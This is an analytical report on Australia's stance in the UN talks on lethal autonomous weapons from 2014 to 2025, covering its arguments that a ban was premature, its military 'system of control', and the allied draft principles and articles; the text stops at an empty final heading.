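# Australia's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks, 2014 to 2025

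## Why did Australia call a ban on autonomous weapons premature?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. UN diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) but have not agreed on a legal definition. A few existing machines come close to being autonomous weapons. Ray Acheson's *Seeking action on autonomous weapons* (2016) named Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and destroys radar emitters, and the American Phalanx system, which detects, tracks and fires on missiles and aircraft approaching a warship.

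In 2014 states began talks in Geneva on whether lethal autonomous weapons need new international law. Australia took part from the start and argued in the early years that a ban would be premature. Its argument involved both international humanitarian law (IHL) and "meaningful human control". IHL, the law of armed conflict, obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions in attack. Many states and campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control as well, which means people would have to keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force.

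### The treaty and its consensus rule

The talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties, which numbered 123 by 2016, decide by consensus, so one state can block a result that all the others want. Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) points out that a single objection could have blocked even the 2013 decision to start the talks. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, and her reports are the fullest public account of the early meetings. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, a small group including the United States, Russia, India and the United Kingdom used the consensus rule in December 2021 to block progress towards regulation.

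States can negotiate weapons treaties outside the CCW. Wareham (2016) recalled in *Report on Activities* that frustration with the CCW led Canada and then Norway to start separate negotiations, which produced the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

The parties first held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. These meetings did not bind any state, and the chair issued the 2014 report on his own responsibility. In December 2016 the treaty's Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all parties, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the Group consists of state delegations, and it too adopts its reports by consensus.

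### What Australia said, 2013 to 2018

Australia first spoke about autonomous weapons on 14 November 2013, the day before the parties agreed to hold talks. In *General Exchange of Views* (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, 2013), it supported an informal discussion of what the weapons were, what military use they had, and what legal and humanitarian questions they raised.

Australia's statement to the May 2014 meeting, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2014), was short. According to Wareham, Australia said that the subject of autonomous weapons had raised more questions than answers, that any such weapon would have to comply with international law, and that a definition might separate offensive from defensive weapons.

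The public record contains no Australian statement from the April 2015 meeting. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) lists 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, and Australia is not among them. Australia is also missing from *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), a list of the papers delivered, compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Wareham's notes show Australian delegates only asking questions, including one about target selection and one about how society might react to such technology in ten or twenty years. That November, Anne Giles asked for more informal talks in Australia's *National Statement on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

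Australia's position emerged in 2016. Wareham recorded that at the April meeting Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said existing IHL was sufficient. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence who wanted a ban, quoted two more passages of Australia's official position that week in an article republished by CSIRO, the national science agency. In them, Australia warned that fully autonomous systems able to kill might be closer than many had imagined, and that any agreed limit on autonomy would be hard to define, implement and verify.

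At the Review Conference in December 2016, Ambassador John Quinn (2016), in *Statement by Australia*, called a "sweeping prohibition" premature. Australian diplomats repeated this judgement twice in November 2017 and again in November 2018. Foreign minister Julie Bishop also repeated it in March 2018, as SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported. Italy, France and Switzerland had used the same word in April 2016, when 14 states supported a pre-emptive ban, meaning one agreed before a weapon is in wide use.

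The word "premature" implies that a ban may be appropriate later, but Australia did not say in its statements of December 2016, November 2017 or November 2018 what would have to change before it would support one.

### The missing definition

Australia gave its fullest list of reasons on 21 November 2018, in the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018). The first was the lack of an agreed definition or common understanding of LAWS.

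Countries had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The ten that offered definitions in April 2016 described different machines. Britain meant a system that understands a commander's higher intent and works out for itself how to serve it. Switzerland meant any weapon that could wholly or partly take over tasks that international humanitarian law gives to humans when they use force, whether or not the result was lethal. A ban based on the British definition might have covered nothing anyone knew how to build, while one based on the Swiss definition might have covered defensive guns already in use at sea. Britain concluded that it was too soon to ban "something we cannot define".

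According to Wareham's account, Gro Nystuen, an expert speaker from Norway at the same meeting, said that treaties do not define every category of weapon exhaustively and that negotiators usually settle the definition at the end. If that is right, Australia was waiting for a definition that negotiations normally produce.

In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before such lasers were in wide use. Ecuador, Costa Rica and the Holy See cited it as a model. Walsh noted in the CSIRO article that the protocol doesn't specify a wavelength or wattage, and he expected a shared sense of "meaningful" control to emerge in the same way.

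But a blinding laser is much easier to define. The protocol identifies it by the injury it is designed to cause, and armies could give it up while keeping their laser range-finders. Autonomy has no single purpose or injury. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes it as a spectrum and notes that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it, so a general threshold based on technical criteria alone would be difficult to set. This is a good reason to think that states could not simply copy the 1995 text. Nystuen's point still holds, because states can work on a difficult definition during negotiations. The Group suggested avoiding the technical problem by focusing more on the human's part in the use of force than on the machine's sophistication.

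Walsh was blunter about verification, writing that almost no weapons ban has a compliance regime and citing the bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and biological weapons. He overstated this somewhat, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. Still, states have often thought a ban worth having without inspectors, and Australia did not explain why a ban on autonomous weapons should be different.

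### An unfamiliar technology that might not exist

Australia also said in November 2018 that states lacked a broad understanding of the technology and of how armed forces might use it. By then the informal meetings and the GGE had met for a total of 29 days, and the informal meetings had heard 18 invited experts in 2014, 30 in 2015 and 34 in 2016. In 2013 Australia had hoped that discussion would fill nearly the same gaps. This could mean that the subject is hard, or that talks with no text to negotiate do not produce understanding.

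Supporters of a ban thought that limited understanding of autonomous weapons was a reason to act quickly. According to Acheson's report, the Holy See argued that most prohibitions come only after a weapon has caused mass devastation. The argument for waiting is that a treaty drafted before the weapons are well understood could forbid useful defences and miss the dangerous systems. The central question is whether acting too early or too late would do more harm, and Australia's statements did not address it.

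Australia's statements varied on whether lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) already existed. In December 2016, Quinn said that autonomous systems able to kill combatants or civilians were "in prospect". The Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *Australian Statement* (2017), delivered at the GGE's first session, said that systems with autonomous functions, able to carry out targeting operations that could kill, "may be closer than many of us had imagined". The mission's *Australian Statement* (2018), delivered in April, called the spread of automation in armed forces neither new nor surprising. In November 2018, one reason Australia gave against a ban was that there was "some disagreement" over whether LAWS exist or are viable.

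In the last remark, Australia was reporting a disagreement among states and did not say outright that it shared the doubt. It also limited the remark to LAWS "as described during GGE meetings". If that meant something like the machine Britain described, which could understand a commander's intent, Australia's 2017 and 2018 statements are consistent. Weapons with autonomy in targeting were near, and the doubt concerned only the more futuristic kind. But this reading undermines Australia's argument that a ban was premature, because doubts about a futuristic machine are no reason to delay rules for the simpler weapons that Australia itself thought were close.

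The fact that autonomous weapons did not yet exist is also a weak argument against a ban meant to come before them. In April 2016 Egypt's delegate asked what the difficulty was in banning LAWS before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not. The doubt about whether they were viable is a slightly stronger argument, since few diplomats want to spend years on a weapon that nobody can make. But in November 2017 Australia itself warned that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and "irresponsible actors", and that the technology, unlike some others, would leave no traceable precursor materials. Those risks are a reason to act early, unless such actors would ignore a treaty anyway, and Australia did not say whether it thought they would.

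### The possible benefits

Australian diplomats said in November 2018 that "there is no doubt" that autonomous technology brings benefits, including avoiding civilian casualties. Earlier that year they had cited greater precision and help for commanders in meeting their legal duties.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons at length in 2014. He argued that humans are the weakest point in the chain that leads to a killing, and that well-designed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers do. Arkin agreed with Australia that a ban was premature, but he wanted more restraint than Australia was offering. He supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions, and opposed deploying any system that could not comply with IHL.

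Australia also gave no evidence for the humanitarian benefits it was certain of. In the same statement, it asked the GGE to consider humanitarian outcomes more closely because the Group had not focused on them in 2017 or 2018. Much of the benefit may not depend on removing human approval, since better sensors and guidance can make an attack more precise while a person still approves the target. The benefit counts against a ban only if it comes from removing that approval, as it plausibly does in missile defence, where seconds matter. That would be a stronger argument for exempting such defences than for having no treaty.

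### The law already in force

If international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, new law may add nothing. Australia particularly emphasized the duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons before using them. Two legal experts, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, defended this view at the 2015 meeting and rejected both a ban and a moratorium.

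Acheson thought the first half of the argument was empty, because nobody had suggested that autonomous weapons would be exempt from the law, and the fact that the law applies does not show that it is enough. Each state conducts its own reviews, and the British group Article 36, named after the provision, warned that narrow readings and inconsistent results could let unacceptable weapons through. China's delegate asked in 2015 why states had needed the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the Article 36 provision, which is older than both, was enough. Human Rights Watch added that military lawyers had also called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary.

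Greece asked what the legal basis would be for prohibiting an autonomous weapon that could comply fully with IHL. The Greek delegate was uncomfortable with machines deciding who dies, but doubted that the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience, could support a new body of binding rules. Anyone who objects to delegating killing as such will find existing law insufficient however well the machines perform. Australia's argument considered only whether the weapons could comply with the law, and on that view existing law may be adequate once the machines are good enough.

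Speaking for Australia in 2016, Quinn conceded that weapons designed to learn, and to change how they operate as they learn, would be particularly challenging to test and review.

### "No military utility"

Australia's most distinctive argument was that no competent military would want the weapon people feared. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), Australia's Permanent Mission in Geneva called it a "logical impossibility" for uncontrolled or unpredictable systems to have military utility or to pass a weapons review. A year later, the delegation said only that it believed such systems had no military utility.

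This argument has some force, because a commander gains little from a weapon that may turn on friendly troops. But it fails logically, and Australia itself had supplied a counterexample. In his 2016 statement, Quinn said that mines other than anti-personnel mines, chiefly anti-vehicle mines, would keep their military utility for many states, and that the undetectable and persistent ones posed unacceptable risks to civilians. Armies can't control a mine once they have laid it, yet they have still wanted mines. Australia could answer that choosing where to lay them is a form of control. But then "uncontrolled" would cover only weapons with no human control at all, and the dispute was always about how much control is enough.

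An army can also field an unpredictable weapon by mistake. Darren Ansell, a software specialist who spoke at the 2015 meeting, said an autonomous weapon could fail and kill unintentionally because of missing requirements, faulty code, inadequate testing or unexpected use. The armed groups that worried Australia might not mind much if their weapons were unpredictable.

If Australia was right that uncontrolled systems are useless, a ban on them would not have deprived it of any useful weapon. Wareham made a similar complaint about Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which all said in 2015 that they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons but would not support a ban, even though that seemed to follow. The best defence of Australia's position is that treaty language rarely covers only what it is meant to cover, so a ban on useless weapons might also restrict useful ones, depending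 on how it defined them.

### The 2018 proposal to negotiate

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. According to the United Nations report on that year's sessions, which does not name the sponsors, the aim was to ensure human control over the "critical functions" of these weapons, chiefly selecting and attacking targets.

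A rule that people must keep control over targeting avoided part of Australia's case, because states would not first have to agree on which machines count as LAWS. They would still have to agree on what control means, which was difficult. France had called meaningful human control too vague in 2015, and India said its doubts about the idea had deepened. Wareham held that the duty to keep control and the ban on weapons without it were equivalent, which would explain why governments wary of the ban did not favor the duty either.

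In its statement of 21 November 2018, Australia repeated that a ban was premature and supported extending the GGE's existing discussion mandate, with another ten days of meetings in 2019. It did not mention the three countries' proposal. It had no need to attack it, because a negotiating mandate required the consent of every party and the Group had already recommended more discussion. Australia wanted those discussions to pay closer attention to humanitarian benefits and to "how human control is exercised in modern militaries", and it submitted its own paper on human control in 2019.

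## How was the "system of control" meant to keep people in charge?

Australia submitted two papers of its own to the GGE. *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* (August 2018) describes how the Australian military checks that new weapons are lawful. *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (March 2019) describes everything the military uses to govern the use of force: law, policy, testing, training, orders and review. The legal check is one part of that system.

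In a 2020 planning document, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) called the papers "an attempt to demonstrate how existing international humanitarian law is sufficient", as quoted in Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021). The papers were Australia's main evidence that states did not need a new treaty, so it matters how well the procedures would work for a weapon that picks its own targets.

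### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires a state to determine, as early as the study or development of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". According to Devitt and Copeland, reviewers check for rules that ban or restrict the weapon itself, and compare its expected use with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A review can therefore end in limited approval, such as for use at sea but not in a town.

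A rifle is easier to review than an autonomous weapon, because reviewers mostly need to know how often the bullet hits what the soldier aims at. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Lauren Sanders, a legal researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, gave two of the questions an autonomous weapon raises: whether the software correctly recognises the objects it may strike, and whether it can tell when to abort because something else has come within range of the explosion. Soldiers normally answer such questions when they fire, but reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to answer them long before, from test data and what the developers tell them.

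Devitt and Copeland, citing the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and colleagues, wrote that the law already requires people to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. That supports the view that existing law can apply to new technology. But states review their own weapons, so each decides how much confidence is reasonable, and none has to publish the result. The group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have looked at remedies, including publishing some results, starting a new review when evidence of harm appears, and involving independent bodies in enforcement.

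The ADF has since worked on its methods with other countries. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting that the ADF convened in Sydney in April 2024, following a first meeting in March 2023. Experts from eight states attended the Sydney meeting, and Colonel Damian Copeland, Devitt's co-author, chaired it. Such meetings can improve reviews, but they don't show outsiders whether a particular Australian weapon deserved to pass.

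### The nine stages

Australia told the GGE in March 2019 that its system "incrementally builds upon itself", as Digital Watch reported in *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Devitt and Copeland list the system's nine stages. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) groups them into five steps followed by evaluation, and describes the work in each.

| Stage | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | The government sets the direction, within domestic and international law |
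| 2. Design and development | Designers decide what the weapon can do, where it should work, and what safeguards and controls it has |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Engineers verify the software and measure reliability; lawyers carry out the Article 36 review |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The military accepts the weapon, and personnel learn to use it lawfully |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners choose weapons under guidance from the government and senior commanders |
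| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners set the limits within which the weapon may operate |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Units train and certify for the coming operation |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Commanders apply rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Reviewers examine the use of force, using a record of the decisions |

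Elected politicians also take part. The National Security Committee of Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, authorises ADF deployments, according to The Forge's *Australian Defence Force's legal and ethical responsibilities for the use of force*. However, approving a deployment is very different from approving an individual attack.

Most of this also applies to ordinary weapons. Sanders pointed out that even a soldier firing a rifle works under these layers: the government chose the rifle, testers confirmed how it performs, instructors taught the soldier its limits, and orders restrict when the soldier may fire. The contentious part of Australia's paper was its central claim that these layers can secure human control even if nobody controls the weapon at the moment of attack. According to Sanders, good design and limits on deployment could allow a fully autonomous weapon to carry out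 lethal strikes lawfully, with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

Devitt offered a reason to accept this. A human supervisor may add little when a system acts faster than a person can follow, such as one that fires at incoming missiles, or when it does nothing for so long that the person's attention fails. She proposed an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders, lawyers and engineers would rehearse a mission in simulation, slowing down the fast parts and speeding up the slow ones, and then write down what the system may do and who is responsible.

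Careful thought in advance may well be better than a quick look at a screen. But civilians near a target have not agreed to the decision, whereas patients make decisions about their own bodies. Devitt also left open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for such a document to work.

### A hypothetical loitering munition

Suppose Australia buys a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. This one is designed to attack trucks that carry air-defence radars. It can search an area five kilometres square for 40 minutes, and it has no radio link after launch because the enemy jams the signals.

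The first possible mistake is to order the wrong weapon. If ministers wanted a version that targeted people by their appearance, officials should object at stage one. At stage two, the designers should give the munition a safe way to come down if it finds no target. They should also make sure the operator can see exactly which area it will search and which kind of truck it will look for.

At stage three, testers should find out what the software confuses with a radar truck. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence in a truck when the enemy has only set out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. If the tests show that our munition mistakes some refrigerated lorries for radar trucks at dusk, the lawyers could approve it for daylight use only. At stage four, instructors have to teach operators that limit so they can follow it.

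Once a war begins, planners at stages five and six should keep the munition away from cities and set the size of the search area and the search time. At stage seven, the unit should learn which local vehicles resemble the target. At stage eight, the commander checks recent intelligence, applies the rules of engagement and authorises the launch. A commander who relies on last week's photographs fails at this stage. Stage nine comes after the strike, when investigators may find a fault that everyone else missed, but too late to save anyone it killed.

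In this example, the layers would catch several of these mistakes that a person whose only job was to watch a screen and press a button would miss. A treaty that required only such a person would not ensure that those mistakes were caught.

### When civilians arrive after launch

Even if everyone did their job and the munition's search area was empty of civilians at launch, civilians could enter it before the munition found a target. For example, a bus could break down beside a radar truck 25 minutes after launch, and its forty passengers could get out five minutes before the munition found the truck.

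If the munition had a working radio link and somebody was watching, that person could call off the attack. But that would be human control close to the moment of attack, which Australia's claim was supposed to make unnecessary. The munition might also abort by itself, but this would require designers to give it sensors that detect people, testers to establish how often those sensors fail, and somebody to decide how many people near a target are too many.

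That decision is the hardest because somebody has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Sanders noted that this is not a mathematical calculation, and that the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the military situation. Destroying the radar may matter a great deal while friendly aircraft are approaching, but hardly at all once they have turned back. Nobody can know the value of a particular strike while the weapon is still in development. The commander could avoid the problem with a rule stricter than the law, such as aborting whenever the sensors detect anyone within 100 metres of the target. That rule would prevent some lawful strikes, and it would still depend on the sensors.

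Without a link or reliable detection, only the earlier limits protect the passengers. Sanders described a control of this kind, which people would set when programming or deploying the weapon to prevent strikes where such factors "are not capable of being adequately assessed". Under that rule, the commander should not have sent the munition over a road.

Australia could fairly answer that ordinary weapons have the same gap, since gunners can't recall a shell. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some delegations said that there is always a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision.

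But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, on a spot a person chose. Our commander chose an area and a description of a truck, and left 40 minutes in which things could change. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the delay lasts and how well the commander can foresee what might happen during it. A five-minute search over open sea may be acceptable, but a 40-minute search over a road probably isn't.

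### The 2019 guiding principle

States disagreed about this gap in 2019. The chair recorded that several delegations thought human control depended on being able to intervene after activation. He also noted a view that human judgement remains valid only if it is made reasonably close in time to an attack.

The GGE affirmed eleven guiding principles that year, and the treaty's parties adopted them in November. Ten came from the 2018 talks. Under the new one, principle (c), human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of a weapon complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". States should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities when deciding how much interaction is needed.

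The words about the life cycle fit Australia's paper well. But Richard Moyes, writing for the group Article 36 in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), thought the reference to operational context implied that at least some of the interaction should occur where people can consider that context. He admitted that the phrase might refer to one specific operation or, more broadly, to use at sea. The principle is compatible with both the narrow reading, under which someone has to judge the situation around the radar truck, and the broad one, under which lawyers could consider the context from their offices years earlier.

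Moyes also criticised Australia's paper and a British one as attempts to absorb the problem of autonomy into bureaucratic mechanisms, "all of which are asserted to be effective". He worried that a military could authorise a weapon to act so freely that its commander would be accountable for the results without being reasonably responsible for them. The commander in our example would be in that position, having signed the launch order without making any decision about the forty people beside a bus.

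### Missing standards and diffuse responsibility

Sanders viewed the system of control more favourably. She called it "a useful scaffold" and preferred it to approaches that look for legal compliance at a single point. She also thought it was nothing new, because it restates how the military already acquires and uses weapons. That makes it easy to adopt, but also easy to adopt in name only if nobody puts resources into the problems that autonomy adds.

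Her main criticism was that the system lacks standards for how well the machine must perform, how a limit set at one stage binds people at the next, and which legal judgements depend so much on context that a person has to make them in real time. She reported that people from Australia's government, universities and defence industry had agreed at a conference that the system now needed this detail. For the loitering munition, the standards would include how often it may mistake a lorry for a radar truck and how long it may search before someone checks the area again.

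Sanders also warned that responsibility could become diffuse, with people at each stage assuming that legal compliance was someone else's job. Devitt and Copeland mentioned the opposite danger, that the human operator gets the blame instead of the wider system, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Both could happen in the same case, with nobody feeling responsible before the strike and one operator taking the blame afterwards. Either way, international law holds the state responsible for what its forces do. That may help the victims, but it doesn't establish who inside the military should have prevented the attack.

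### What Defence has added

Defence scientists tried to make some of this practical in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), which grew out of a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations. They offered developers a checklist and a table for recording each ethical risk, what to do about it and who should do it. They also proposed that contractors write a formal legal and ethical plan for larger programs with enough ethical risk. But Devitt, who co-wrote the report, and Copeland acknowledged that the method does not represent the government's views.

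Official policy came later, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers all of Defence's AI, from office tools to weapons. The document has a 2025 copyright date, but the trade publication Cyber Daily reported it as a new release on 19 March 2026, in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026).

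The policy does the most to address diffuse responsibility. An identifiable "Accountable Officer" is accountable for each AI technology at every stage of its life. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable. An officer who hands a technology over to another must document its risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to the new officer. In our example, the warning about refrigerated lorries at dusk should therefore reach the people who bring the munition into service. But Defence's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are not the people who order a launch. Commanders remain accountable for their own contributions, but the policy has no rule for dividing responsibility between them and the officers who approved the weapon.

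For AI in weapons, staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether Article 36 requires a review, and at what stage or stages. This allows repeated reviews, which makes sense for software that changes after approval. Defence also lists the outside bodies that oversee it, including parliamentary committees and auditors, but does not promise to publish its weapon reviews or let an independent body check them.

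The policy doesn't supply the standards that Sanders asked for. AI must "perform reliably against well-defined use cases", but Defence doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Accountable Officers must ensure an "appropriate" control model, and the examples range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with other machines. Defence doesn't reserve any particular targeting decision for a person or limit the time between the last human judgement and an attack. *The challenge is turning it into practice* (2026), an article in The Conversation, similarly criticised the policy as closer to a statement of intent and less detailed on testing and implementation than its American and British counterparts.

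Australia presented its procedures to other governments as evidence that existing law was enough. A policy that covers both office software and missiles can hardly set an error rate for each, and Defence may well have stricter internal standards for particular weapons, but other governments can't assess standards they don't have access to.

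## What did Australia support instead of a treaty?

Australia wanted states to write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, without taking on new legal duties. It co-wrote two texts with the United States and four other allies, principles in 2022 and draft articles in 2023. It also insisted that the work stay in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). By the end of 2025, more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on a different text, but Australia had not joined them.

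### The 2022 principles

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States brought *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* to the GGE in March 2022. The six governments wrote that their advice "may be of particular relevance" when an operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force, and has not identified a specific target before activating the weapon. They gave this description instead of a definition of an autonomous weapon. It covers the loitering munition sent to look for radar trucks, because the commander chose only an area and a kind of truck, but not a missile that homes in on one ship the operator has picked out.

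In 2018 Australia put the lack of an agreed definition first among its reasons for opposing a ban. In 2022 it helped write detailed guidance without an agreed definition. Binding rules probably need a clearer definition than guidance does, but the paper suggests that states could at least start drafting them before agreeing on one.

The six governments said that nobody may use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. They listed twelve good practices, including legal reviews, realistic testing, training, rules of engagement and investigations of incidents. Most of these also appear in Australia's system of control. To reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, states could limit which types of target a weapon attacks and where and for how long it operates, or fit it with a self-destruct mechanism.

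States that accepted the paper would "intend to" implement it "as appropriate" in their national systems and would share their experience voluntarily, so a government could accept it without changing anything.

### The 2023 draft articles

A year later the same six governments submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It has seven numbered articles and often uses the word "must", so it looks much more like a treaty.

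It also includes a definition, which covers weapon systems that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" without "further intervention by an operator". According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, this is the new definition in the Pentagon's rules of that year. The group Article 36 objected to the word "lethal" because almost any weapon can kill, so the word does not distinguish one kind from another. The objection matters for a munition that seeks out and attacks radars, because its makers could say that it attacks equipment, even though the crew may be sitting inside.

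Article 1 would prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or spread terror among them. It would also prohibit designing one for attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or for attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible. The word "invariably" makes the rule on excessive harm very narrow, because a weapon that would kill far too many people in any town but nobody on the open sea would not break it.

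The rule on responsibility is also easy to satisfy, because a military could comply by always holding the commander responsible, even if the commander had little idea what the weapon was about to do. Richard Moyes had raised much the same concern about Australia's 2019 paper. The sponsors partly addressed it elsewhere in the draft. They said that developers must ensure that a weapon's effects can be anticipated and controlled, as far as distinction and proportionality require, and that states should train personnel to understand the weapon's limits.

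Articles 2 to 5 cover the use of weapons that pass these tests. Soldiers may rely on a machine to choose targets only if they act in good faith and with due diligence, which may depend on how well the machine is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The weapon needs "adequate reliability". Before an attack, commanders should consider all the relevant information they have, which may include whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon is operating.

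This last point would help in the example of the bus that breaks down beside a radar truck. The commander could not defend the launch by saying that the road was empty at the time, because the commander should have considered traffic over the full 40 minutes. But the draft would not require anyone to watch the munition after launch, since monitoring is only one of the precautions that commanders "may" find feasible. It also gives no figure for adequate reliability, one of the standards that Lauren Sanders found missing from the system of control.

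Under Article 6, states would deploy autonomous weapons only within a general framework of training, domestic law, human command, incident reports and investigations. Australia could probably have accepted nearly all of this without changing its procedures.

The group of sponsors grew to eleven by 2025. UNODA lists Poland as joining for a second revision in 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* adds Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the group's list for 2025 adds Czechia. All the sponsors other than the United States are its military allies.

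### Do the articles add anything to existing law?

Supporters of a treaty say the draft articles forbid only what is already unlawful. The sponsors conceded most of this. Article 1 begins with what IHL prohibits, and Article 7 provides that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

The sponsors respond that spelling out the law is worthwhile. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that states should specify how the rules of IHL apply to these weapons and how to implement them. This argument is reasonable, because an engineer can build in a limit on how long a weapon searches but gets very little guidance from an instruction to "take feasible precautions". If many armed forces adopted the same reading of the law, a commander who ignored it would also find it harder to claim that the law was unclear.

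The draft goes slightly beyond restating existing law. Existing law prohibits the use of an indiscriminate weapon, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check for this during development, but Article 1 of the draft addresses the design itself. The draft also calls for legal reviews by every state, including those, such as the United States, that never joined the Protocol and so are not bound by Article 36. But because of the draft's Article 7, a state that skipped a review or designed a forbidden weapon would break no new rule.

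The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL worldwide, agrees with the sponsors that existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, but it still wants a treaty. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats the existing rules as neutral about technology and therefore applicable to these weapons. In May 2023, the GGE agreed on a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits. The ICRC said in *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) that this could form a basis for new international rules, but that more specific and practical regulation was necessary.

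Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It also recommends mandatory limits on the rest, covering targets, duration, area and human supervision. The sponsors' draft does not ban weapons that target people, and it treats most of the same limits as measures for states to consider, so a state could decide not to use them.

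One argument for leaving that choice to states is that they can adapt safeguards to the circumstances. A time limit that makes sense over a road may be pointless over open sea, and a commander may know things that a treaty's drafters could not. But a state could also drop a safeguard, and if it stayed within existing law, the draft articles would give other governments no legal basis for complaint. A voluntary text also seems unlikely to restrain the "irresponsible actors" Australia had worried about in 2017.

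### Australia's votes and statements, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Australia considered the subject "not yet ripe" for a treaty, which is close to what Quinn said in 2016. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it opposed treaty negotiations for the time being and opposed any parallel forum.

Australia nevertheless voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second set up informal consultations in New York, to be held "in full complementarity with" the GGE's work, according to UNODA. The 2025 draft noted the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. None of the resolutions opened such negotiations, so Australia could vote for all of them without changing its position.

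Australia spoke for 21 states at the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that at least 96 states took part. In *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published by Australia's mission to the United Nations, the 21 states said that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the GGE had the military, technical and legal expertise, and offered the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. They invited countries outside the CCW to join it.

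The CCW's consensus rule has let a few states block negotiations and dilute the GGE's reports, according to *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In November 2025 the CCW's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In a written statement, Australia (2025) condemned "obstructionist tactics" that had prevented formal debate that year and in recent years. It still said it was convinced that the CCW was "equipped to address new weapons technologies". It promised to do its utmost for a successful GGE outcome, but did not say whether success would mean a treaty.

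In the same statement Australia reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the suffering caused by anti-personnel mines and to the treaty that bans them, which states had negotiated outside the CCW. Australia could object that the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the mine ban, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do less good without the main producers. That objection is serious, but it also applies to the mine ban, which Australia evidently thinks was worth having.

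### The rolling text

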